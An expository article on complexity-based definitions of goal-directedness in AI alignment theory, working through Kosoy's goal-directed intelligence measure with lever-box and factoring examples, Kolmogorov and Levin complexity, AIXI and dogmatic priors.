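# Complexity-based definitions of goal-directedness and the computational cost of finding optimal policies

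## Policies, priors, utilities and description length

Complexity-based definitions of goal-directedness are attempts to state mathematically when a system's behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal. Roughly, behaviour counts as goal-directed when a short description of a goal and some beliefs accounts for it, and any other way of producing it would require a much longer description. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, proposed the main definitions: "goal-directed intelligence", in a 2020 forum comment, and the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), in 2023. Both use decision theory to define acting well given one's beliefs, and algorithmic information theory to measure how short a description of an object can be.

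Suppose an observer can put a system in any situation and watch what it does, but can't look inside it. Can the observer tell whether the system pursues a goal, and if so, which one? A burglar who tries every door of a house in turn pretty clearly wants to get in. A river flows around hill after hill and ends in the sea, but hardly anybody believes it is looking for the sea. That hypothesis would predict the river's end point fairly well, though we can predict its whole course, including the end point, from gravity and the shape of the land.

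### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's answer, in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is based on prediction. One can predict what a system will do from the physics of its parts, or from its design, as people do when they trust an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. One can also ascribe beliefs and desires to the system and work out what it would be rational for it to do, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. This is the only practical way to predict a strong chess program, because nobody can trace what all its transistors are doing. Anyone who knows the game can still predict that the program won't give away its queen for nothing. Dennett holds that people have good reason to ascribe beliefs and goals when doing so predicts better, or with less effort, than the alternatives, and that nothing further about the system's insides has to be true. He extended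 the stance even to thermostats. Ascribing goals also compresses the description of a system, since "wants to win, knows the rules" is a few words long and replaces an enormous table of positions and replies.

However, the fact that such an ascription fits a system shows very little. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) develops a mathematical analogue of Dennett's idea. In it, a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment, with a hidden success signal, in which those responses give the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. This environment represents both the system's beliefs and its goal, and need not resemble the real one. Every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, and in general it has many. McGregor and colleagues consider this a strength, because they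 regard the intentional stance as an observer's choice. But it is the obstacle for anyone who wants to distinguish the chess program from the river, and Kosoy addresses it by penalising interpretations for their complexity.

### Behaviour or internal structure

Kosoy's definitions grew out of a debate on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, about whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah saw no clear way to separate goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. He thought an agent seemed clearly goal-directed if it searched over its possible actions and took the one that did best on some measure of goodness, but he allowed exceptions, such as an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A. This kind of search is also not necessary, since many humans pursue goals without consulting a goal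 stored in their brains.

On 3 December 2018 Shah argued that coherent preferences do not entail goal-directed behaviour, because for any behaviour one can construct a utility function that it maximises. On 8 June 2020 Adam Shimi argued that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour, not structure. On his view, two systems that would act alike in every environment are equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table and the other has a homunculus inside. People care about goal-directedness because it bears on whether a system is safe and competitive, and both of those depend on what the system does. In practice, source code is usually the only evidence available, but Shimi treats it as a way to work out how goal-directed a system is, not as part of the definition.

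Commenters were not persuaded. One compared goal-directedness with anger, which helps to predict whether somebody will throw a punch. Two equally angry people can still differ in how dangerous they are, and a definition based on outward signs would count a good actor as angry. Another objected that goals cause behaviour, so one cannot infer what goals depend on from the fact that safety depends only on behaviour. Shimi granted that his argument from safety and competitiveness probably failed, but he still held that identical behaviour should be judged equally goal-directed.

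Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, favoured a structural definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). He prefers to define goal-directedness by mechanism, in terms of search, because one can then ask how likely a training process is to produce such a system. He thinks the intentional stance doesn't help answer that question. The two approaches can disagree about the same machine. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses an example from automata theory, in which a deterministic machine that emulates a non-deterministic one is non-deterministic by its behaviour and deterministic by its workings. Shimi later softened the contrast in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, pointing out that a purely structural definition also constrains what a system does, so everyone needs to know which behaviours count as goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*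 (2025) examines the assumptions behind both approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Kosoy wrote her 2020 comment after a correspondence with Shimi, and she starts from his side of the dispute by asking how far a purely behavioural view can go. She later suggested that one might regard the result as a formalisation of the intentional stance. The comment gives a definition that counts the computation required, and a reply she added below it gives another that counts only description length. Both definitions use no information about the system except its behaviour.

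"Behaviour" here covers what the system would do after every possible course of events, including those that never happen. This somewhat weakens the lookup-table objection. One of Shimi's critics doubted that anybody could build two generally intelligent systems with the same complete behaviour unless they did basically the same thinking; an infinite table could match the behaviour without the thinking, but nobody will ever encounter one. The critic meant this as a point against behavioural definitions, but it seems to help them at least as much. If complicated behaviour requires a certain kind of machinery, then a measure of how hard the behaviour is to produce already carries information about the system's internals.

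### Policies, environments and utilities

Kosoy works in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward. At each step, a system takes an action from a finite set and receives an observation from another finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the action that follows it.

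Consider a box with two levers, left and right, and a lamp that is either lit or dark after each press. Play lasts three steps. There is one possible history before the first press (the empty one), 4 before the second and 16 before the third. A policy that never randomises picks a lever after each of these 21 histories, so there are 2²¹ such policies, a little over two million. Most of the differences between them can't affect play, because they concern what a policy would do after presses that it never makes. If policies that always play the same way are counted as one, there are only 128.

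Now suppose boxes come in two makes. In a left-handed box, the left lever lights the lamp with probability 0.8 and the right lever with probability 0.2. In a right-handed box, these probabilities are reversed. Each make is an environment. An agent's prior, ζ, is the set of beliefs it holds before acting, in the form of a weighted mixture of environments. If the agent doesn't know which make it faces and thinks the two are equally likely, its prior gives each a weight of 1/2.

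The mixture ζ behaves as a single environment, so the same symbol can stand for both a set of beliefs and an environment. Under ζ, the first press of either lever lights the lamp with probability 0.5. If the agent presses left and the lamp lights, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a left-handed box to 0.8, and a second press on the left then lights the lamp with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In each type of box, the chance that a press lights the lamp doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Under the mixture it does, because earlier presses and their results are evidence about which type of box the agent has.

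A utility function, U, gives each whole history a number. Usually it is a discounted sum of rewards: every step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. Let the reward be 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark, and let γ be ½. Then U = r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/4, and three lit lamps are worth 1.75. (For histories that never end, Kosoy multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which keeps U between 0 and 1.)

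One policy is to press left first, then stay with the same lever if it has just lit the lamp and switch levers if it has not. Under ζ, this policy can lead to eight histories.

| Lamp | Levers pressed | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| lit, lit, lit | left, left, left | 0.26 | 1.75 |
| lit, lit, dark | left, left, left | 0.08 | 1.50 |
| lit, dark, lit | left, left, right | 0.08 | 1.25 |
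| lit, dark, dark | left, left, right | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| dark, lit, lit | left, right, right | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| dark, lit, dark | left, right, right | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| dark, dark, lit | left, right, left | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| dark, dark, dark | left, right, left | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The expected utility of a policy is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 1.01. The policy "always press left" gets 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875. No policy gets more than 1.01 under this prior. Pressing either lever gives equally strong evidence about the make of the box, so the agent gains nothing by experimenting and can simply press whichever lever looks better. A policy is optimal for U and ζ if no other policy has higher expected utility.

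A policy is optimal only relative to a prior and a utility function together. The same policy would also be optimal for an agent that wanted the lamp dark, if it believed that pressing the same lever again usually changes whether the lamp is lit and that switching levers usually does not. Different combinations of beliefs and goals can therefore make the same policy optimal, which makes it hard to infer a goal from a policy.

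### Description complexity

The description complexity of an object x, known in textbooks as Kolmogorov complexity and written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program has to run on a particular computer, and the theory uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory or time.

The Python program `print("01"*500)` produces a 1,000-bit string of alternating 0s and 1s. The program is 15 characters long, or 120 bits at eight bits per character. A 1,000-bit string generated by coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, which takes slightly more than 1,000 bits. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a program that short. K is low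 when a string has any regularity that a program can use, including one that is hard to see. A thousand binary digits of π look like coin tosses but have a short program.

A string's K depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. Running Python programs on another machine requires an interpreter of, say, a million bits. Putting the interpreter in front of a Python program gives a program for the other machine, so the second machine's K exceeds the first's by at most a million bits for every string. The same holds in the other direction with a different constant. For a single string, though, this bound is weak, because somebody could build a universal machine with our 1,000 coin tosses wired in, which prints them when given a one-bit program. Kosoy concludes that a sharp concept can't rest on the length of a single description and needs quantities that can grow without limit,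 so that any constant eventually stops mattering.

Also, no program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Add a few hundred bits of instructions to go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The resulting program is less than 11,000 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, so the program for K cannot exist. One can still approach K(x) from above by running all short programs in parallel and noting the shortest that has printed x so far. A shorter one may still be running, and there is no general method for determining whether it will ever stop.

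Policies, environments and utility functions also have a description complexity, since a program can compute the rule instead of printing a string. The stay-or-leave policy for the lever box takes a line or two, however many steps there are. A policy chosen by tossing a coin for each history needs a table, which takes 21 bits for three steps and about 367 billion bits for twenty. With endless play, most policies have no description at all, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers and far more policies than that.

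### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The prior for the lever box was a mixture of two hand-picked environments. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* dates to 1964, removes the need to pick them. The Solomonoff prior used here, ζ0, is a mixture of all computable environments, each weighted by roughly 2 to the power −K. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Every computable environment starts with a positive weight, so evidence can make any of them the most probable. In the lever example, each press shifted the odds between the two makes by a factor of four, which is two bits. At that rate, fifty more presses favouring an environment than counting against it would offset a hundred-bit disadvantage in its starting weight. The mixture as a whole is not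 computable, although every environment in it is, and Kosoy's definition without limits on computation depends on this difference.

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected utility under ζ0. Marcus Hutter introduced this ideal agent and gave it a full treatment in 2005. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as a Bayes-optimal reinforcement learner, meaning that it acts as well as its prior and evidence allow. In Hutter's version, the reward reaches the agent as part of each observation. With three steps and two kinds of box, a person can find the best policy on paper by working backwards from the last press. AIXI does the same for every computable environment at once and over far longer histories, which no computer can do. A single line of mathematics defines the policy, but K is infinite for it because K counts only descriptions that a machine can run,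 and no program computes AIXI.

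## Two simple definitions and why they fail

Kosoy rejects the obvious definition, that a policy is goal-directed if it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. Every policy satisfies it, because one can build the policy into either the utility function or the prior.

### The contrived utility

Hardly anybody would call a policy for the lever box purposeful if it pressed left, then right, then left, whatever the lamp did. But suppose that each step brings a reward of 1 if every press so far matches this policy's, and 0 otherwise, regardless of the lamp. With γ = ½, the policy earns 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75, which is the maximum. A policy that first departs from it at the third press earns 1.5, one that departs at the second earns 1, and one that departs at the first earns nothing. So the policy is optimal whatever the prior, because it earns the full reward in any environment. Any policy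 that never randomises is optimal for a reward built this way. If a policy does randomise, the reward can go to any press it might make.

Shah's 2018 argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function rests on a construction of this kind. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that he was not the first to make this observation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same idea to prove that a suitable reward function exists for a well-behaved AI system. That function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, the set of all histories in which the system behaves as its user intends. As long as H isn't empty, any optimal policy then stays within H with probability 1. The same proof works if H is instead the set of histories that some given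 policy can produce, however pointless that policy is.

Shah's own version is slightly more lenient. It gives a reward of 1 at every step where the action matches the policy's, even after an earlier departure. One of the 2018 paper's authors pointed out that this can fail if play may end early. Suppose that pressing left breaks the box, and let γ be 0.9. The left-right-left policy gets 1 for its first press and then nothing. A policy that presses right first and then follows the original gets nothing for the first press but 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for the next two. Under the stricter rule, a single departure loses all later reward, so the original policy stays optimal. Shah replied that he had assumed play never ends, in which case either rule works.

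Shah's example was a robot that only twitches, perhaps because a random number generator drives its motors. A commenter worried that such a robot might seize resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah answered that it would not, because if the robot breaks down, the utility function it was maximising assigned a 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. The function fits whatever happens, so it does not help predict what the robot will do next.

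### The punishing environment

One natural repair is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world, and not on the agent's own actions. Kosoy herself has suggested a similar restriction. It rules out the contrived utility, but a contrived prior can have the same effect even when the goal is sensible. Let the reward be 1 when the lamp is lit, as before, and imagine a box that works normally as long as the agent presses left, right, left, but whose lamp goes dark forever at the first wrong press. An agent that is certain it has such a box, but doesn't know which make it is, expects a reward of 0.875 from that sequence and at most 0.75 from anything else.

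The problem remains without the seemingly unfair assumption that the agent is certain about one bizarre box. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that it arises even when the agent gives some weight to every computable environment, as the Solomonoff prior does. They start from any such prior and mix it with a punishing environment, which behaves as the original prior predicts until the agent departs from a chosen computable policy, then gives zero reward forever. The weight of the punishing environment depends on a small number ε. With ε = 0.01 and total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent is just over 99% sure that departing leads to permanent zero reward, so it expects less than 0.01 from any departure. It therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

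Experience never corrects this belief, because the two parts of the mixture differ only after a departure and the agent never departs. The punishing part therefore keeps its initial weight. Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy has a prior of this type under which only that policy's actions are optimal. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives another version of the construction, which pairs each environment with a punishing copy and assigns the copy much more weight.

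### Requiring a simple goal and simple beliefs

Both constructions contain a complete copy of the policy. A program for the contrived utility must compute what the policy would do at each step. Conversely, anyone with the contrived utility can recover the policy's behavior by trying each lever and seeing which one yields utility. The policy and the contrived utility therefore have the same description complexity, up to a constant. The same is true of the policy and the punishing environment if the underlying box is simple.

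This suggests a second definition: a policy π is goal-directed if it is optimal for some U and ζ for which K(U) + K(ζ) is much smaller than K(π). The definition requires the kind of compression that Dennett's intentional stance achieves for a chess program.

Ronny Fernandez made a similar proposal in reply to Shah, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. One could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" over and over, or with a program that models the whole world and picks the action with the best consequences according to a utility function that favours twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Fernandez also allowed a looser test, on which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it that way is your best way to predict it. Shah objected that many of his relatives have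 no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. A test based on program length avoids this objection, since it doesn't depend on what anyone knows about laptops, but it has a worse problem.

### The collapse

Suppose that play lasts a fixed number of steps. There are then finitely many policies that never randomise, and at least one of them is optimal, because a randomising policy only earns an average of what the others earn. Take the shortest programs for U and ζ, and put them inside a larger program that does the following:

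1. List all the non-randomising policies in a fixed order.
2. For each one, go through every possible history, multiply its probability under ζ by its utility under U, and add up the results.
3. Output the first policy in the list with the highest total.

The instructions for these steps are the same whatever U and ζ are. If they take c bits, the whole program has length K(U) + K(ζ) + c, and it outputs an optimal policy, π*. Therefore

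K(π*) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c.

Suppose the utility takes 300 bits, the prior 500 and the search 2,000. In a programming language where each program marks its own end, joining programs adds no bits, so π* has a description of at most 2,800 bits. A longer game adds only the few bits needed to write down the number of steps. As Kosoy points out, "optimal policy for U and ζ" is already a description of the policy. The second definition requires a policy to be far more complex than its goal and beliefs, and π* never meets that requirement, even though it pursues the goal as well as any policy can.

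Commenters on LessWrong had much the same argument about whether simple problems can have complex solutions. One gave the example of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The statement is short and the known proofs are very long. But a short program can search through all possible proofs until it finds a valid one, so some proof has low K, although this would be an impractical way to find it.

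The result also undermines Fernandez's test. By adding a fixed number of bits to the shortest program for any policy, one can describe the policy as optimal for a contrived utility. So every policy, including the twitching robot's, has a description in terms of a goal that is within a constant of its shortest description. Switching to another programming language can also shift lengths by a constant. Fernandez accepted that people using different languages would disagree by a constant about how agent-like a system is, but the test never measures anything larger than a constant.

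The proof assumes that programs exist to compute U and ζ, and that the search can tell which of two totals is larger. If all the probabilities and utilities are fractions, the comparison is exact. If a program can only approximate them to more and more decimal places, the search will eventually detect any difference between two totals, but it can never confirm that they are equal and may run forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, describe the same problem with actions, where choosing between two equally good ones is easy, since either will do, but finding out whether they are equally good is hard. The search can avoid this problem by accepting a policy within some small margin of the best, which they show a program can always find when the prior is computable. This also works for endless play with discounting, because the distant future hardly matters. With γ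 = 0.9 and utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.001. The search also needs a rule for ties, and here it takes the first policy in the list. The tied policies it passes over cause a separate problem.

### Complexity that serves no purpose

If the utility is 0 for every history, every policy is optimal under every prior. This includes a twenty-step policy chosen by coin tosses, whose table takes about 367 billion bits. Its supposed goal and beliefs take only a few lines to describe, so this random policy easily passes the second definition, even though π* fails it.

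The utility doesn't have to be constant, either. If only the first press affects the utility, a policy that chooses that press well and the rest at random is still optimal. A prior can also have the same effect as a constant utility. Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for agents with a finite lifetime, which gives weight to every computable environment and still makes all policies optimal. The prior includes a copy of each environment for every way of swapping the meanings of the actions at each step. These copies have equal weight, so on average the agent's actions don't affect what it observes.

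In all these cases the policy is complicated, but pursuing the goal didn't require it to be. "Always press left" does just as well under a constant utility and has a very short description. The definition should therefore use the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ. This rules out the coin-tosser, but on its own it rules out every other policy too, because π* does at least as well as any policy. The simplest policy that does at least as well as π therefore has a complexity of at most K(U) + K(ζ) + c bits, for any π, U and ζ.

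### Short descriptions as a sign of goals

Another contributor to the forum debate proposed nearly the opposite test, under which goal-directed policies are the ones with *short* descriptions. A typical lookup table can't be compressed. But suppose an agent is trained to get out of a maze, with a reward of 1 at the exit and the same small penalty on every other square. The procedure that assigns these rewards only has to recognise the exit, so its length doesn't depend on the size of the maze, and neither does the length of the description "what training on these rewards produces". If the rewards instead vary from square to square with no pattern, the description has to list them all and is as long as a lookup table.

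Because of the collapse, a simple goal and simple beliefs always have an optimal policy with a short description, but not every policy with a short description is goal-directed. Shah's counterexample was the policy that always chooses action A, which is about as simple as a policy can be and has no goal that he would recognise. The proposer agreed, because such an agent does nothing to make sure it can still take action A if something gets in its way. Another commenter suggested excluding the policy because its goal concerns only the agent's own output. The proposer found this distinction useful here, but did not think that goals must always be about the world. Such a restriction would not exclude the policy in the punishing environment, where the box goes dark at the first press on the right, because "always press left" is then the best way to achieve a goal about the world, keeping the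 lamp lit. A better reason to exclude the policy is that ascribing a goal to it does not shorten its description, since "always press left" is already as short as any goal and beliefs that would explain it.

A further comment on the same proposal comes closer to identifying the problem, which is that description complexity ignores computing time. Its example is a chess program with 100 bytes of code to recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes of code that trains a neural network by self-play, and a trained network that takes up a billion bytes. The finished player has a description complexity of at most 50,000 bytes, because a program of that length can train the network, even if this takes a year, and then play. K also ignores the time needed for the search in the collapse proof, which for a twenty-step lever game would have to go through about 2 to the power of 367 billion policies. Working backwards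 from the last press is much faster, but the number of histories still grows fourfold with every step.

Kosoy's first solution is to count this computation towards a policy's complexity, so that a policy with a short description no longer counts as simple if it is very slow to find. She initially thought this was the only solution, but then noticed that the definition can keep plain description length if the prior ζ is uncomputable, as the Solomonoff prior is, because the search program would have to contain a program for ζ, and none exists.

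## Goal-directed intelligence with computation counted

To measure the computation behind a policy, Kosoy models the machine that carries it out as a probabilistic automaton, which has a finite number of internal states. At each step, the automaton receives an observation, which together with the current state determines the probabilities of the next action and the next state. The state is the automaton's only memory of the past. The stay-or-leave policy for the lever box needs just two states, "pressed left" and "pressed right", because it only has to remember which lever was pressed last.

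A finite table specifies everything such a machine can do in one step, so a Boolean circuit can do it too. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, 2025) measures a circuit's size by its number of gates and its depth by the longest path from an input to an output. If 1 stands for left and for lit, and 0 for right and for dark, the stay-or-leave policy takes a single gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs are equal. The inputs are the last lever and the lamp, and the output is the next lever. If a policy randomises, its circuit has coin tosses as extra inputs.

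Finally, a universal Turing machine runs a program that outputs the circuit. For the chess player, the 50,000 bytes of training code are the program, and the trained network of a billion bytes is the circuit. Kosoy compares the circuit to a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its output back to itself as memory.

### The five costs

A policy built this way has five resource requirements, two for running the circuit and three for the program that produces it. The right-hand column gives rough figures for the chess player.

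| Cost | How Kosoy measures it | Chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Description | length of the program | 400,800 bits |
| Running time | number of gates in the circuit | 2³⁸ |
| Running space | depth of the circuit or bits needed to store the state, whichever is larger | a few thousand |
| Time to produce the circuit | steps the program takes | 2⁷⁵ |
| Space to produce the circuit | memory the program uses | at least 8 billion bits |

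The number of steps is based on a year of training on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second. The number of gates is based on a billion one-byte weights, each used in one multiplication per move. *On the circuit complexity of the standard and the Karatsuba methods* (Sergeev, 2016) gives a circuit of 299 gates for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the multiplications alone need about 300 billion gates. Kosoy interprets the time and space needed to produce the circuit as the resources used in training, and the circuit's own size and space as the resources needed to use the trained system.

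Her resource-weighted complexity, C, adds these up:

C = program length + a × log₂(gates) + b × running space + c × log₂(steps) + d × memory

The coefficients a, b, c and d are weights, and any of them can be zero. Each bit of program length always has weight 1. A policy's C is the lowest weighted total over all programs that produce a circuit for it.

With a and c set to 1 and space not counted, C is at most 400,913 bits for the chess player. The year of training accounts for 75 of those bits, less than ten characters of code. For a program that contained the trained network, C would be more than 8 billion bits. For a year of training to add that much, each doubling of the training time would have to add about 100 million bits. So C includes computation, but computation adds very little to it unless the coefficients are high.

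Space appears without a logarithm because it is already on the same scale as the logarithm of time. A program with s bits of memory has about 2ˢ possible configurations and loops forever if it repeats one, so it either stops within about 2ˢ steps or never stops. Likewise, a circuit of depth d needs at most about 2ᵈ gates for each bit of output.

### Why times enter as logarithms

Kosoy takes the logarithm of the number of steps so that a brute-force search over n-bit strings counts about as much as writing n bits down. If a lock has a 40-bit code, one program can open it by containing the code, which takes 40 bits. Another can try every code until the lock opens, which takes up to 2⁴⁰ steps, and log₂(2⁴⁰) is also 40. If C counted steps directly, the search would count as up to about a trillion bits, and hard-coding the answer would nearly always count as fewer bits than computing it.

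Leonid Levin had combined length and time in the same way decades earlier. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines his measure, Kt(x), as the minimum of program length plus log₂(running time) over all programs that output x. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that any string w can be hard-wired into a program, so Kt(w) is at most the length of w, plus the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. The logarithm accounts for the time needed to write out w.

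Another reason to add these two quantities is that Kt then equals the logarithm of the time a blind search takes to produce x. Marcus Hutter's *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a search that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l a share of 2 to the power −l of the total time. If that program needs t steps, it finishes once the whole search has taken 2ˡ × t steps, and the logarithm of this is l + log₂(t). Levin's paper, *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984, revised 2026), adds that trying candidates in order of Kt solves any search problem as fast as any algorithm can, up to a constant factor. Hutter warns that the constants are huge.

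A program can therefore compute Kt, although no program can compute K. Once a search has found a program that outputs x and whose length plus log runtime is 100 bits, it can stop every program after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, since any slower program would have a higher total. The same argument works for C as long as C counts the time to produce the circuit. If C counts neither that time nor the memory, no program can compute it.

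Complexity theorists also use the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed time limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines this measure alongside Levin's. It excludes any program that exceeds the limit, even by one step. C has no such cut-off, and a policy's program can make up for being longer by running faster.

### The inequality

Kosoy defines goal-directed intelligence, g, as follows. A policy π has a score of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ whose expected utility under ζ is at least that of π satisfies

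C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ0||ζ) + C(U) + g.

The condition covers every policy that does at least as well as π, so it depends on the one that needs the least computation. This rules out the coin-tosser under a constant utility.

C(U) is the complexity of the goal, with computation counted. To measure utility functions the same way as policies, Kosoy encodes them as automata too. A program outputs a discount factor, a circuit that updates a state after each action and observation, and a circuit that turns the state into a reward. For the utility function that gives a reward when the lamp is lit, the state is one bit recording whether the lamp is on. The state belongs to the utility function and tracks whatever in the history affects the reward, as Kosoy explained to a commenter who took it for the state of the world. A contrived utility function is about as complex as the policy it contains, so subtracting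 C(U) leaves g near zero.

The remaining term is the penalty for the agent's beliefs. ζ0 is a resource-bounded version of the Solomonoff prior. It mixes all environments that a finite automaton can implement, each weighted in proportion to 2^(−C), so environments get less weight if they have long programs or are slow to compute. Schmidhuber's "speed prior" applies the same idea to Kt.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how badly ζ predicts what ζ0 generates. Because ζ and ζ0 both respond to an agent's actions, Kosoy writes them as two mixtures of the same environments, compares the weights, and takes the lowest divergence over all such pairs of mixtures. The divergence is at most 10 bits if ζ includes ζ0 with a weight of 1/1,024, and infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ0 allows. Kosoy intends the term to measure the complexity of the agent's beliefs and to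 exclude dogmatic ones, but it is doubtful that it does either, since the 10-bit limit holds whatever makes up the rest of ζ.

The score of π cannot exceed C(π), because π is one of the policies that do at least as well as π. Every machine that anyone could build therefore has a finite score. Kosoy calls a policy π perfectly goal-directed if its score is infinite, which means that for some U and ζ of finite cost, no finite automaton can match its expected utility. Such a policy must be optimal. If another policy did better, a finite automaton could copy it for long enough to beat π, since discounting makes the distant future almost worthless.

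The lever box shows that finite automata can't pursue some goals optimally. The stay-or-leave policy is optimal for three presses but not for four. If the left lever gives lit, lit, dark, the policy switches to the right, although the evidence still favours a left-handed box. In endless play, the best policy has to count how far the evidence favours one make of box over the other, and this count can grow beyond what any finite number of states can track. But this doesn't yet give the counting policy an infinite score, because an agent that believes in only two environments rules out nearly all the environments in ζ0, so its prior gets an infinite penalty.

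### A factoring example

The definition relies on goals that are easy to evaluate and hard to achieve. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anybody knows, hard. Suppose the penalty is 100 bits for each doubling of the number of gates or of the steps needed to produce the circuit, with no penalty for space.

A utility function could equal 1 if the agent names either prime factor of one fixed product of two 64-bit primes. Its program has to contain the 128-bit product, which can't be compressed much because there are around 2¹¹⁴ such products. It also needs a circuit that checks whether the agent's answer divides the product. A policy that always outputs one of the primes contains 64 bits and has a circuit that computes nothing, so it is simpler than the utility and the score is zero. Storing one of the primes and comparing the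 answer with it would make the utility simpler, but then it would be about as complex as the policy. The difficulty of factoring doesn't affect the score, because the policy doesn't have to factor anything. A puzzle with one fixed answer can only produce a nonzero score if its answer is much longer than its statement.

The products now arrive as observations. At each step a box shows the product of two random 64-bit primes, the agent replies with two 64-bit numbers, and it gets utility 1 if they multiply to the number shown. The agent's prior puts weight 2⁻²⁰ on ζ0 and the rest on this box, which keeps the penalty for the prior to at most 20 bits. The ζ0 part can change expected utility by less than a millionth, so the figures here exclude it.

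A circuit can check an answer by multiplying two 64-bit numbers and comparing the result with the given product. Sergeev's formula for the school method gives at most 22,111 gates for the multiplication, and the comparison takes another 255. Karatsuba's method, which replaces four half-length multiplications with three, reduces the multiplication to 15,526 gates. That would save about 100 bits of C, but the instructions for the more complicated circuit would probably cancel the saving.

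The obvious way to find the answer is trial division, with about 2⁶² odd numbers of the right size to try. A circuit has no loops, so it needs a separate divider of roughly 2¹⁵ gates for each number. Pollard and Strassen's faster method multiplies the candidates together in blocks of about 2³² and tests each block's product. If the product shares a factor with the number shown, the prime is in that block. With a fast way of computing all the block products together, this takes very roughly 2⁶⁰ gates. The program lengths below are guesses, and the step counts assume 128 steps for writing out each gate.

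| Task | Program length | Gates | Steps | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an answer | 2,000 | 2¹⁴ | 2²¹ | 5,500 |
| Factor by trial division | 2,500 | 2⁷⁷ | 2⁸⁴ | 18,600 |
| Factor by blocks | 5,000 | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁶⁷ | 17,700 |

If 5,500 bits really is the minimum for the utility, trial division shows that a perfect factoring policy scores at most 13,100 with this goal and prior. The block method lowers this limit to 12,200, and a better algorithm would lower it further. Establishing a lower limit on the score takes a proof that every policy that does as well needs many bits, rather than another algorithm. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. In principle one could try every program that needs fewer bits, but there are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them.

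The gap grows as the numbers get larger. For 256-bit products, checking an answer requires only about 400 bits more, because the circuit is four times as large and takes four times as long to write. Factoring by blocks requires about 7,200 bits more, and the limit on the score rises to 19,000. This growth matters more than any single figure, since a different universal machine could change all the program lengths in the table by a constant.

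### Optimisation power

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed goal and prior, her score is essentially a quantity that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and asks what share are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, so a share of one in a million gives about 20 bits. He also suggests applying the idea to plans, by comparing a plan's expected utility with that of all other possible plans.

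The lever box has 128 distinguishable policies for three presses. "Always press left" has an expected utility of 0.875, and 80 of the 128 policies do at least as well, so its optimisation power is 0.7 bits. The stay-or-leave policy is one of 8 optimal policies, which gives it 4 bits.

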